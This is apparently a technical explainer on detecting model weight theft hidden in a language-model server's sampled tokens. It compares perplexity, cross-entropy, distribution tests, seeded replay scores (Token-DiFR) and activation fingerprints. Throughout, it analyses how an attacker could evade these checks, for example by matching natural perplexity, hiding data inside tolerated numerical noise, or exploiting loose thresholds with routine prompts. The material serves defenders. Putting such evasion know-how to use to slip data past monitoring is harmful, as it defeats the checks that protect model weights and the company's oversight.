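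In 2024 Adam Karvonen proposed a perplexity filter for detecting weight theft. As Rinberg and colleagues describe it, the filter uses a reference language model trained on harmless traffic to measure how surprising each response is, and flags responses with unusually high perplexity. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token, in bits. If the reference model gave the four tokens of a short reply probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the average surprisal would be 1.5 bits and the perplexity about 2.8, equivalent to choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time.

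Checking perplexity works well against crude theft. If a server sent tokens drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 131,072, the average surprisal would be at least 17 bits whatever reference model the defender used, and the perplexity would be at least 131,072. No normal reply comes close. The defender needs only one pass through a reference model for each response, and doesn't need the seed or a copy of the model that produced the text.

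However, the filter only blocks text whose perplexity is above a set limit. Honest replies vary widely in perplexity because some subjects are more predictable than others, so the defender has to set the limit high enough to let the unusual ones through. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that a capable attacker could keep its text's perplexity at natural levels. Text carrying a perfectly hidden payload would, by definition, have the same range of perplexities as honest text.

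### Average cross-entropy

Karvonen and colleagues tested a more precise version as a baseline for their own method. They computed the surprisal of each served token under the verifier's copy of the model, then averaged it over a batch of tokens to get the cross-entropy. This measure resembles perplexity, but it compares the text with the model that should have generated it, whereas the filter compared text with harmless traffic in general.

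If the server is honest, the average should settle near the entropy of the model's own distribution, which is 1.20 bits in the train example. A server that ran at temperature 2 instead of the correct 1 would choose "full" and "early" too often, and its average would rise to 1.57 bits. The detector needs to run the correct model over the text once, but it doesn't need the seed.

Karvonen and colleagues report that cross-entropy remained effective for major sampling bugs, wrong temperatures and models compressed to lower precision, although for some faults, including compression, it needed about five to ten times as many samples as the seeded score gap. It did better than the score gap in two cases, the server at temperature 1.1 and the faulty sampler that sometimes chose evenly between the two leading tokens. Both ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model whose honest setups differed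 so much from one another. When the researchers pooled those setups and limited the detector to flagging 1% of honest batches, cross-entropy could separate both faults from honest noise, while the average score gap could separate neither.

A higher temperature pushes every choice slightly towards less likely tokens, and averaging over thousands of tokens reveals this small, steady shift. The score gap picks up only the rare mismatches, which the large honest gaps of the A100 server can hide. The score gap was weak in these cases partly because of how the researchers combined the scores. It did find these faults when they gave more weight to rare, large gaps or replayed the responses on the same setup that had produced them. The researchers recommend that defenders run several detectors side by side.

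A more basic problem with using cross-entropy to detect hidden data is that many different distributions have the same average. In experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, the cross-entropy detector performed near chance on a misconfigured server that matched the honest average, but the server was still detectable from the score gap.

The honest average is also hard to determine because it depends on the subject. A response that counts upwards has a much lower cross-entropy than one that lists random numbers, even if the server sampled both correctly. A change in what customers ask can therefore look like a change in the server. Karvonen and colleagues also found small but consistent shifts in cross-entropy between GPU types. They compared each suspect server, which used one GPU type, with honest responses from several types, so their classifiers sometimes scored slightly better than chance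 on servers that cross-entropy should not have been able to distinguish.

### Tests that compare whole samples

*Model Equality Testing*, by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, compares the full distribution of responses instead of a single average. It is meant for customers who want to check which model a service is running but can see only the text it returns.

As Karvonen and colleagues describe the method, it takes one set of responses from a trusted copy of the model and another from the service, and computes a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. This requires a rule for scoring how similar two texts are. Gao and colleagues use one based on the Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two texts have different characters or tokens. The test then compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets:

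$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

Here $k$ is the similarity score, $x$ and $x'$ are trusted responses, $y$ and $y'$ come from the service, and the bar means an average over pairs. If both sets come from the same distribution, responses are as similar across the sets as within them, so the terms cancel apart from chance variation.

The train example shows the arithmetic when two words score 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Two honest draws match 51% of the time. Two draws from the server that picks evenly match 33% of the time, and an honest draw and a draw from that server also match 33% of the time. The statistic is 0.51 + 0.33 − 0.67, which is about 0.18 using the unrounded figures. It would be zero for two honest servers.

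The test can detect any difference that the similarity score reflects, and the customer needs no logits, seed or knowledge of the sampler. But it requires a collection of responses from each side, and the trusted copy has to generate its collection from scratch. The result applies to the service as a whole, so a defender can't use it to identify which response carried a payload.

In 2025, Xiaoyuan Zhu and colleagues proposed a different test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it takes one response per prompt from the service and typically 100 from a local reference copy of the model. It scores each response by the logarithm of its tokens' ranks, where the model's most likely token has rank 1 and the next has rank 2. It then finds where the service's score falls among the reference scores. If the service runs the same model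 in the same way, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so over many prompts the positions should be spread evenly. Too many positions near one end or in the middle indicate a different distribution.

Generating the reference responses makes the test computationally demanding. A replay needs one prefill pass for each response, while the rank test needs 100 newly generated responses for each prompt. If generation takes three to five times as long as prefill, the rank test needs 300 to 500 times as much computing for responses of the same length. Comparing whole distributions also makes the test less sensitive. Zhu and colleagues reported that their test could not reliably tell a model compressed to 8 bits from the original. Karvonen and colleagues say their seeded method finds differences of that kind within a few thousand tokens, but they compared their own experiments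 with a rival method's published result rather than running the two side by side.

Both tests make sense for an outside customer, who often has no seed. An AI company guarding its own weights has the logits, settings and seed of every response, so it gains nothing from a method that does without them. Both tests also look for a difference between distributions, so they cannot detect a payload that leaves the distribution unchanged, however many samples the company collects.

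### Using the seed

Cross-entropy, the two-sample test and the rank test should all fail to detect a server that uses the wrong seed. Such a server runs the right model at the right temperature, so its responses follow the honest distribution exactly. An honest server given a different seed could have produced the same text.

But the log records which seed the server was supposed to use, so Karvonen and colleagues could test the same text more narrowly, by checking whether an honest server would have written it with that seed. When they replayed wrong-seed responses from the two smaller models with the correct seed, they could reliably detect the fault from 100 to 500 tokens, about the length of one response.

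Like the wrong-seed server, a perfectly hidden payload yields words that are plausible for the model but did not come from the recorded seed. The theory of Cachin and of Hopper and colleagues still applies, but the honest distribution is now the one for a known prompt and a known seed, which is much narrower.

In the train example, the ordinary distribution has 1.20 bits of entropy. With a known seed and exactly repeatable arithmetic, only one word would be possible and the entropy would be zero. If rounding noise made honest servers send one particular alternative 1% of the time, the entropy would be 0.08 bits, about a fifteenth of the original. Hopper and colleagues' theorem doesn't protect a payload that exceeds the honest entropy, so a protected payload would have to be much smaller than under random sampling.

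The seed doesn't have to be secret for this to work. An accomplice who knows the seed can predict the honest server's response, but that doesn't give the compromised server any more responses to choose from. But the server must not be able to pick its own seeds, because it could then choose among all the responses that different seeds produce.

Numerical noise is the only thing left for an attacker to exploit. For each position, the verifier must know the fixed-seed distribution, which gives the probability that an honest server would send each token when the seed is fixed and only that noise varies.

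## The variation that remains once the seed is fixed

Two honest servers that use the same seed can disagree only because their arithmetic gave slightly different probabilities. Rinberg and colleagues therefore treat the list of token probabilities as random. Each time an honest server processes a text, rounding produces one list $p$ out of a range of possible lists, $\mathcal{P}$, some of them more likely than others. The sampler takes that list and the seed and returns a token. The fixed-seed distribution gives the probability that this token is $t$:

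$$P(t \mid \text{seed}) = \Pr_{p \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[\text{Sample}(p, \text{seed}) = t\right]$$

The seed stays the same throughout, and only $p$ varies.

The fixed-seed likelihood is the probability that this distribution assigns to the token the server sent. In the simplest version of the scheme, the verifier flags any token whose fixed-seed likelihood is below a threshold, which the defender sets using honest traffic. The range $\mathcal{P}$ depends on which machines the defender counts as honest.

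### A draw close to a boundary

Suppose three tokens, A, B and C, have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the server uses the inverse probability transform. A covers the interval from 0 to 0.5, B covers 0.5 to 0.8, and C covers the rest. Rounding moves the boundary between A and B slightly from run to run. Assume that its position is normally distributed around 0.5, with an illustrative standard deviation of 0.005.

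If the seed gives a draw of 0.497, an honest server sends A whenever the boundary between A and B lies above 0.497. The draw is 0.6 standard deviations below the boundary's average position, so the probability of A is Φ(0.6), or about 0.73, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. B has the remaining 0.27. The server would send C only if the other boundary moved by about 0.3, which practically never happens. The entropy of this fixed-seed distribution is about 0.85 bits, compared with 1.49 bits for someone who doesn't know the seed. More than half of the unpredictability remains because the draw landed next to a boundary.

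With a draw of 0.25, the boundary would have to move by 50 standard deviations before an honest server sent anything except A, so almost no variation remains.

| | Next-token distribution | Fixed seed, draw 0.497 | Fixed seed, draw 0.25 | Fixed seed, draw 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 73% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.49 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

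Most draws, like 0.25, are far from either boundary. If the boundary between B and C is equally noisy, only 6% of draws fall within three standard deviations of a boundary. Averaged over all draws, about 0.03 bits remain, and the seed accounts for the other 1.46 bits. Two honest runs would choose different tokens about 1.1% of the time. That is close to the mismatch rates researchers have measured, but the agreement is partly luck because real text has many positions with only one plausible token.

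The table also shows why perplexity cannot replace the fixed-seed likelihood. Suppose the draw is 0.25 and the server sends B. A perplexity filter would not flag B, because it is an ordinary continuation with a probability of 30%. But an honest server would have sent A with that seed, so the fixed-seed likelihood of B is practically zero. If the draw is 0.9, an honest server must send C, even though C is the least likely of the three and raises the perplexity.

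Averaging the fixed-seed distribution over all possible seeds gives the next-token distribution. A detector without the seed can use only that average.

### Estimating the likelihood from one replay

A defender could measure the fixed-seed distribution directly by running every logged position hundreds of times on honest servers and counting the results. For live traffic, this would take far more compute than serving the customers. The verifier instead replays the response once and uses a mathematical model for the noise it has not observed.

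For servers that use the inverse probability transform, Rinberg and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues describe the same method, Token-IPT-DiFR. (DiFR stands for "divergence from reference".) The verifier recovers the draw $u$ from the seed and works out the interval from $a$ to $b$ that belongs to the served token. It then replaces the single point $u$ with a bell curve around $u$, and calculates how much of the curve lies inside the interval:

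$$\log\left[\Phi\left(\frac{b-u}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\left(\frac{a-u}{\sigma}\right) + \varepsilon\right]$$

Here σ is the width of the curve, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents taking the logarithm of zero. In the example, with σ = 0.005, the share inside A's interval is 0.73 and the share inside B's is 0.27. These shares match the earlier answers because moving the draw to the left has the same effect as moving the boundary to the right.

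The method assumes that the noise follows a bell curve with the same width, σ, at every position. The width can't be exactly the same everywhere. In a choice between two tokens at temperature 1, raising one logit by 0.02 moves a boundary at 0.5 by 0.005, but it moves a boundary at 0.99 by only 0.0002. A single σ will therefore be too large at some positions or too small at others. Karvonen and colleagues note that the right σ may also change with the temperature.

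The defender also has to allow for noise on both machines. The verifier's probabilities come from a single run and may be slightly off, so σ should describe the difference between two runs.

### The score gap

For servers that use the Gumbel-max trick, the corresponding method is Token-DiFR. It uses the score gap, which is the prescribed token's lead over the served token once the seed's noise is added:

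$$\text{gap} = (z_{\text{prescribed}} + T g_{\text{prescribed}}) - (z_{\text{served}} + T g_{\text{served}})$$

where $z$ is a logit, $g$ is the seed's noise value and $T$ is the temperature. In the earlier train example, the totals were 2.5 for "full", 2.1 for "late" and 0.4 for "early". The gap is therefore 0 if the server sent "full", 0.4 if it sent "late" and 2.1 if it sent "early".

The seeded margin is the difference between the two highest totals, here 0.4. An honest server sends a different token only if rounding overcomes this margin, so when the margin is large, practically every honest server will send the prescribed token. A very small margin makes the position a near-tie, and a mismatch there may well be innocent.

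Two tokens with dissimilar logits can be in a near-tie once the seed's noise is added. The logits of "late" and "full" differ by 1, and the noise happened to bring their totals closer together. Another seed could have put the totals 5 apart, making the choice of token at the same place in the text a certainty.

Because temperature scales the random noise but not the logits, a defender can compare gaps from responses with different temperatures. At temperature zero there is no noise, so the gap is the difference between two logits. Karvonen and colleagues emphasise in the 2026 conference version of their paper that customers can therefore audit an open model at this temperature without the provider's help. A dishonest provider could defeat the audit by running the correct model only when a customer asks for temperature zero. With logged seeds, the same method works at other temperatures and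 on any past request in the log.

Sometimes the verifier's filters remove the served token, so its total counts as minus infinity and the gap is infinite. This happens even on honest servers, when rounding puts a token just inside the filter's cut-off on one machine and just outside it on the other. When Karvonen and colleagues used the same setup for server and verifier, this affected 0.01% to 0.05% of honest tokens, depending on the model.

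One infinite gap would make the average for a whole batch infinite, so the researchers cap every gap. The choice of cap can change the number of tokens they need by more than a factor of five. For detecting compressed models, the best cap was usually the gap that one honest token in 1,000 exceeds. A higher cap, which only one in 100,000 exceeds, worked better for rare bugs because it let the few very large gaps count for more.

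Token-DiFR in this form requires no explicit model of the noise, only the assumption that a larger gap is less likely to come from an honest server. But the size of a gap doesn't give its probability, since a gap of 0.4 could be routine on one server and very rare on another.

### From a gap to a likelihood

To turn the gap into a fixed-seed likelihood, the verifier needs a noise model again. The usual one assumes that rounding adds independent, bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ to each logit. The difference between two such noise values has a standard deviation of σ√2. The logarithm of the probability that this noise closes the gap is therefore

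$$\log \Phi\left(\frac{-\text{gap}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Karvonen and colleagues leave out the √2, so their σ measures the noise in the gap rather than in each logit. In either version, the result depends heavily on σ. For the server that sent "late" with a gap of 0.4, the version with the √2 gives "late" a probability of 0.2% when σ = 0.1 and 39% when σ = 1.

This formula compares only two tokens, and gives every matching token a probability of one half because a match has a gap of zero. Rinberg and colleagues use a fuller calculation that compares the served token with all of its leading rivals. They draw a noise value for the served token, find the probability that each rival, with its own noise added, falls below it, and multiply these probabilities. They repeat this for many noise values and take the average. Any noise value that would push the served token below the filters' cut-off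 contributes zero to the average. If the server sent "full", which leads "late" by 0.4, this gives a probability of about 99.8% with σ = 0.1.

Neither assumption about the noise is quite realistic. Rounding early in the model can affect many logits together, so their noise may not be independent. If all the logits rise by the same amount, the gap between any two of them doesn't change.

Honest gaps also have a longer tail than a bell curve. For Llama-3.1-8B running on the same setup as the verifier, one honest token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.12, and one in 10,000 had one above 1.93. A bell curve fitted to the first figure would make the second practically impossible. The resulting score is therefore only a rough estimate of probability, and Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is imperfectly calibrated.

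### How much noise to assume

Rinberg and colleagues tried values of σ from 0.001 to 1. Suppose a defender flags every token with a log-likelihood below −5, which is a probability below 0.67%. Φ reaches 0.67% at about −2.47, so by the formula above, the largest gap that avoids a flag is 2.47 × √2 × σ, or about 3.5σ.

| σ | Largest gap that passes | Average number of words that pass in the train example |
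|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0035 | 1.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.035 | 1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.66 |

The last column averages over all possible seeds. A word with next-token probability $p$ comes within $G$ of the winning total with probability $pe^G / (1 + p(e^G - 1))$. The average is the sum of these probabilities over the three words.

At σ = 1, the defender accepts tokens up to 3.5 logits behind the prescribed one. In the example, an average of 2.66 of the three words pass, so knowing the seed hardly narrows the choice. Nearly all honest tokens pass too, but this low false-positive rate is easy to reach because the detector accepts almost everything.

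Raising σ from 0.1 to 1 helps the defender little on a quiet server. In the matched test with Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than one honest token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.35, excluding the few that the filters removed. The larger σ could therefore prevent at most about one false alarm per 1,000 tokens, but it would more than double the number of words that pass.

A defender has more reason to choose a large σ for Qwen3-30B-A3B on an A100, which is noisier. One honest token in 1,000 had a gap above 4.02 there, and even with σ = 1 the check would flag more than one honest token in 1,000. If the defender sets a single σ for the whole company, high enough for the noisiest server, the check becomes weaker on all the others. A separate σ for each serving stack would avoid this.

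### Simulating the noise

Some samplers are too complicated for a formula, so Karvonen and colleagues propose a Monte Carlo method, which estimates the served token's fixed-seed likelihood by repeated simulation. The verifier adds random noise to its logits, runs the sampler on them and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The estimate is the share of runs that return the served token. To save time, the researchers add noise only to the 100 highest logits and rule out the rest.

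Simulation needs no assumptions about how the sampler works, but it still assumes independent bell-shaped noise of a chosen width. It also can't distinguish between very small probabilities. Tokens with probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in a million will probably both have a count of zero after 1,000 runs. This matters less at the threshold of −5, because a borderline token would turn up about seven times. The researchers found that simulation often worked nearly as well as the formulas.

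Simulation may be most useful for speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model accepts or replaces them. The verifier needs to know whether each token was accepted or replaced, so Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the server record this, though they have not tested the idea. In a weight theft, the compromised server would write those records, so the defender could not simply trust them. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that future systems could also check the draft model's part.

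### Tests on matched hardware

Karvonen and colleagues tested Token-DiFR on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They report collecting about a million tokens from each configuration of each model, although their detailed tables list between 380,000 and 810,000. The faulty configurations included weights compressed to 4 bits, an 8-bit cache, a temperature of 1.1, the wrong seed and the simulated sampler bug. They used half of the tokens to set up each detector. They then drew random batches of up to 10,000 tokens from the other half, averaged the scores in each batch, and measured how well the averages separated faulty batches from honest ones.

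When the server and the verifier used the same GPU type, GPU arrangement and software, Token-DiFR reliably detected every fault in all three models within a few thousand tokens. For the two smaller models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights or a wrong seed. Detecting the 8-bit cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

Token-DiFR needs this many tokens because a faulty server still sends the prescribed token most of the time, and a matching token has a gap of zero. With 4-bit weights, Qwen3-30B-A3B still produced the prescribed token about 93% of the time. The mismatches are still noticeable on matched machines, because an honest server running this model produces only about one mismatch per 1,000 tokens.

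Karvonen and colleagues also published exact AUC scores for this model. AUC is the chance that a random faulty batch scores higher than a random honest one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table below gives a stricter version, which counts only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches.

| Fault | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
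|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

These scores appear to come from the harder comparison with several honest setups, since the wrong temperature is never detected. The paper's headline claim is that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. This holds for the ordinary AUC, which is 0.9993 for this model. The stricter measure, which matters more to a defender who has to investigate every alarm, is 0.977 at 300 tokens.

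Scores for single responses of 300 tokens will also vary more than scores for these 300-token batches. The researchers drew the tokens in each batch at random from the whole collection, but in real traffic, honest mismatches tend to cluster in certain responses.

These tests all used faulty servers, and none used a response that carried a payload. Compressed weights affect every response throughout, so evidence builds steadily as the verifier checks more tokens. But an attacker may leave most tokens unchanged and know roughly how much honest noise the defender tolerates. The wrong-seed server is the closest to a tampered one, but it is easy to detect because it ignores the recorded seed at every position. The number of tokens needed to find a fault is therefore a poor guide to how many are needed to find a payload.

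### Fingerprints of the computation

The verifier learns very little from a matching token, and nearly all tokens match. Some methods get more information from each token by looking at the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes before its logits. These differ slightly between a compressed model and the original even when both choose the same token. A full record of the activations would be too large to keep, so the server saves a short summary, or fingerprint.

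*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) builds the fingerprint from the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer. It uses large values because rounding affects small ones more, especially when two nearly equal numbers cancel. The server records these values once every 32 tokens and packs them into the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. Storing all the last-layer activations for 32 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 262,000 bytes. The verifier unpacks the fingerprint and accepts it if enough of the values' exponents match and their remaining digits are close.

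In tests by Ong and colleagues, fingerprints from honest servers always passed, even when the server and the verifier used different GPUs or attention kernels. The method rejected every response that came from the wrong model or whose prompt had a hidden addition, such as an instruction to always praise tacos. Smaller changes were harder to detect. The margin between 8-bit and 16-bit calculations was small, and the researchers expect that a verifier may need the same hardware and attention software as the server to tell them apart reliably.

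Karvonen and colleagues propose an alternative called Activation-DiFR. The server and the verifier share a random matrix that projects thousands of activations down to a handful of numbers while roughly preserving the distances between sets of activations. The server saves its numbers, and the verifier computes its own and measures how far they are from the server's. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, four tokens were enough to perfectly separate servers using 4-bit weights from honest servers under the stricter AUC measure, compared with about 1,000 for Token-DiFR.

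Activation-DiFR also needs less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. To detect an 8-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999 on matched H200s, it needed 0.28 bytes per token, compared with 0.56 for TOPLOC. Noise between different machines makes activations harder to compare too. When an A100 served the responses and an H200 checked them, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

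Ong and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of fingerprint shows that the sampler chose the words. In their example, a provider writes the response with a cheap model, runs the expensive one over the finished text, and passes the check. They leave checking the sampler to future work.

The wrong-seed test confirms the weakness. Under the stricter measure, Activation-DiFR scored 0.51 on the wrong-seed server, no better than guessing, even with 16 tokens. The server had run the right model properly, so its activations were correct. The ordinary AUC was 0.87, probably because the honest collection mixed different types of GPU.

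Karvonen and colleagues point out that fingerprints still deter a provider that wants to save money. To produce valid fingerprints for a compressed model's text, the provider would have to run the full model as well, which removes the saving. This deterrent doesn't apply to weight theft, because a compromised server already runs the real model and the attacker isn't trying to save on computing.

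## Why the baseline is hard to estimate for a single prompt

Activation fingerprints can't show how a server sampled its tokens, so a defender still has to estimate the fixed-seed distribution. Defenders could check a noise model directly by measuring how often honest servers differ at a given position, but this is rarely practical for live traffic. They have to combine evidence from other positions, machines and prompts instead, and these averages can be badly wrong for the prompt they are checking.

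### The cost of direct measurement

Suppose that honest servers send a particular alternative token at some position once in 10,000 runs. A defender who replays the position *n* times expects to see that token *n*/10,000 times, and chance makes the count vary by about its own square root. To reduce this variation to 10%, the defender needs about 100 sightings, and that takes a million replays:

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p\,\epsilon^2} = \frac{1}{0.0001 \times 0.1^2} = 1{,}000{,}000$$

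Here $p$ is the true rate and $\epsilon$ is the relative error (one standard deviation). Easier goals still take many replays. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the defender needs about 30,000 replays in which the token never appears. Measuring the rate within 10% takes about 15,000 replays even for a token with a probability of 0.67%, the probability at the earlier log-likelihood threshold of −5.

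A prefill pass processes every position at once, so a million replays would cover a whole response. But if prefill is three to five times as fast as generation, the check would still take 200,000 to 330,000 times as much compute time as generating the response. The result would also have little further use, because the fixed-seed distribution depends on the prompt, the seed and all the earlier tokens, and that combination will almost never occur again.

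The replays also have to vary as the live service's responses do. On an idle machine, a million replays might all give the same answer. The defender would need to mix batch sizes, GPU types and software versions in the same proportions as the live service. The log doesn't record the batch, so the defender would have to estimate those proportions too.

Regenerating the whole response many times doesn't help much, because runs can be compared at a given position only if all their earlier text is identical. In Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman, the most common version appeared 78 times, so only about 78 runs were still comparable by the end of it. Collecting a million observations at that point would have required about 13 million complete answers.

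Prefill avoids this problem, but its noise differs slightly from generation noise. A defender could instead generate one token at a time and substitute the served token after each step. This would copy the server's calculation more closely but lose prefill's speed advantage.

A million observations are much easier to collect from different positions, since 2,000 honest responses of 500 tokens are enough. But they give only an average mismatch rate, and the rate varies enormously between positions. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found overall rates of 0.40% to 1.75%. When they sorted honest tokens by seeded margin, roughly 10% to 40% of those in the group with the smallest margins mismatched, depending on the model, compared with fewer than 0.1% in the group with the largest margins.

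### Where noise models fail

Noise models predict rare events least accurately. Those predictions also matter most, because a defender who checks millions of tokens can't tolerate many false alarms.

Rinberg and colleagues found that about 0.1% of honestly sampled tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B received the most suspicious score possible, the same score as many tokens that the server had practically no chance of sending. The test covered at most 250,000 tokens, so 0.1% is at most about 250 tokens.

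Moving the threshold can't remove these false alarms, because a threshold low enough to pass the 250 tokens would also pass every other token with the same score. With this score alone, the false-positive rate can't fall below about 0.1% per token, or one flagged token for every two honest responses of 500 tokens. Rinberg and colleagues therefore add a second signal, the token's rank by raw logit, which requires no noise model. Most honestly sampled tokens rank within about the top 16.

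It is not known why the scores fail. One possible cause is the filters' cut-off, since rounding can lead the verifier to rule out an honest token. Karvonen and colleagues found that this happened to 0.01% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's tokens when the server and the verifier had the same setup, and to 0.11% or 0.12% on the three other honest setups that ran vLLM. The higher rates are close to the figure that Rinberg and colleagues report. But in the procedure that Rinberg and colleagues describe, the verifier adds noise to the served token's logit before applying the cut-off, so a token just below the cut-off should get a middling score. The filter explanation is therefore most plausible if their software was stricter than the written procedure.

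Another possibility is that the noise doesn't follow a bell curve, which can be roughly tested with data from Karvonen and colleagues. With one A100 as the server and an H200 as the verifier, one honest Qwen3-30B-A3B token in 100,000 had a score gap above 9.13. If the noise were independent and bell-shaped with σ = 1, the largest value Rinberg and colleagues tried, a given rival token would overcome a gap of that size about five times in 100 billion. The top-k filter leaves at most 49 rivals, so such mismatches should affect fewer than three tokens in a billion. The observed rate was thousands of times higher. It is based on only about six tokens in a sample of 629,000, but even one would be very unlikely if the noise were bell-shaped.

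Extreme gaps like these could occur if the noise is tiny at most positions and large at a few, in which case no single σ would fit both kinds of position. Expert routing might cause this, because a rounding difference only occasionally changes which expert a token uses. Results from two models that Karvonen and colleagues served on a single A100 are consistent with this explanation. One token in 10,000 had a gap above 6.53 with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, compared with 2.05 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model.

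A third result complicates this explanation. When four A100s ran Qwen3-30B-A3B together, one token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.75, compared with 4.02 on a single A100. The model, router and type of GPU were the same, so something specific to the single-GPU setup, perhaps its choice of kernels, must have contributed. A defender could record which experts each machine used and check whether the large gaps coincide with changes in routing.

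Correlated noise could also make the scores wrong. Noise that raises one token while lowering its rival moves the gap more than independent noise would. If the two are perfectly negatively correlated, the standard deviation of the gap is 2σ, while the usual formula, which assumes independence, gives 1.41σ.

### Which machines to include

Defenders can avoid some of these assumptions by setting the threshold directly from honest scores, but they must then choose which machines supply those scores. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest responses from several setups, detection barely changed for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the detector missed the wrong temperature and the occasional sampler fault when it used the pool, although it found both on matched machines.

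The detailed figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B explain why more data didn't help:

| Server | Average score gap | Tokens that the verifier's filters removed |
|---|---|---|
| One H200, same setup as verifier | 0.00 | 0.01% |
| Four H200s | 0.00 | 0.11% |
| Four A100s | 0.00 | 0.12% |
| One A100 | 0.02 | 0.11% |
| One H200 at temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.40% |

(The averages exclude the tokens in the last column, because their gaps are infinite.)

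The detector averaged the gaps in each batch of tokens. To pass 99% of honest batches, its threshold had to be high enough to allow those from the single A100, which averaged about 0.02. The server with the wrong temperature averaged close to zero. Larger batches make both averages more precise, but the faulty server still falls below the threshold.

The last column suggests that counting the tokens the filters remove would be a better test. In a batch of 10,000 tokens, the filters would remove about 40 from the server with the wrong temperature and at most about 12 from any of the honest servers. This is probably because a higher temperature spreads the probability over more tokens, so the server's top-p filter keeps some that the verifier's filter removes. It also helps explain why Karvonen and colleagues got better results when they gave more weight to rare, extreme scores.

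The more direct solution is to estimate a separate baseline for each setup. The verifier then has to know which machine produced each response. It should get this from the company's records, because a compromised server could misreport its hardware. The company also needs enough honest data for every setup. Karvonen and colleagues collected about 630,000 tokens from most of their setups, so each figure for the most extreme 1 in 10,000 tokens depends on about 63 tokens.

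Karvonen and colleagues suggest a simpler option for everyday use. The defender keeps one reference setup, deliberately introduces a small change such as an 8-bit cache, and accepts differences of that size. This saves the work of cataloguing every honest machine, but the margin seems too loose to guard against weight theft, because an attacker could use the extra tolerance to hide data. On an H200, one token in 1,000 exceeded a gap of 0.01 without the 8-bit cache and 1.80 with it.

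Whichever machines the defender chooses, they must have been uncompromised when they produced the data. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues assume a period during which the company knows the server is clean. If an attacker was already active then, the defender would build the attacker's changes into the baseline, so the guarantee covers only deviations that begin after calibration.

### How prompts differ

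Even on a single machine, some prompts produce more honest mismatches than others. A choice between two tokens shows why. With Gumbel-max sampling at temperature 1, the chance that small numerical noise changes the winner is approximately

$$\Pr(\text{mismatch}) \approx p\,(1-p) \times \text{average size of the noise in the gap}$$

where $p$ is the probability of one of the tokens. The factor $p(1-p)$ measures how often the seed's random draws leave the two totals almost tied.

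Suppose the noise in the gap averages 0.016. Honest servers then disagree 0.4% of the time when both tokens have a probability of 50%, but only 0.016% of the time when the probabilities are 99% and 1%. A 500-token response would average two honest mismatches if every choice were 50/50, and 0.08 if every choice were 99/1. An original story is closer to the first case, and counting to 200 is closer to the second.

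Long prompts might also add noise, since attention has more numbers to sum. Rinberg and colleagues tested prompts of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 tokens from LongBench v2, a collection of tasks based on long documents. They gave 100 prompts to each of three models (the two Llama models and Qwen3-30B-A3B) and generated up to 500 tokens per prompt. The trade-off between false alarms and room for hidden data got slightly worse as the prompts grew longer, an effect the researchers call relatively minor.

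That is reassuring for typical documents of these lengths, but the test provides little information about rare events. A hundred responses of 500 tokens contain at most 50,000 tokens, so an event that affects one token in 10,000 would appear about five times. The results are also averages over 100 prompts, so a few unusually noisy prompts could easily go unnoticed.

Subject matter may have a larger effect. Rinberg and colleagues expect that creative writing and unusual topics could trigger false alarms, and recommend that a person review such cases. A new kind of customer could therefore look suspicious only because the defender's honest data contain few similar prompts.

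### Right on average, wrong for a particular prompt

A threshold that flags 1% of honest responses overall may flag far more or far fewer for a given type of prompt. Suppose that 95% of prompts are routine and 5% are open-ended:

| Type of prompt | Share of traffic | Honest responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 0.2% |
| Open-ended | 5% | 16.2% |
| All prompts | 100% | 1.0% |

The defender has met the 1% target. But about one in six honest responses to a novelist who uses the service is flagged, and the threshold for routine prompts is looser than it needs to be.

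Statisticians call the 1% figure a marginal guarantee, because it averages over all prompts. A conditional guarantee would hold the rate to 1% for each prompt separately. A marginal guarantee may be enough for ordinary quality control, but in weight theft the attacker's accomplice writes its own prompts, and these needn't resemble the ones used to compute the average. Extra mismatches can pass under the loose threshold if the accomplice's prompts are routine, and a real alarm may be lost among the false ones if they are open-ended.

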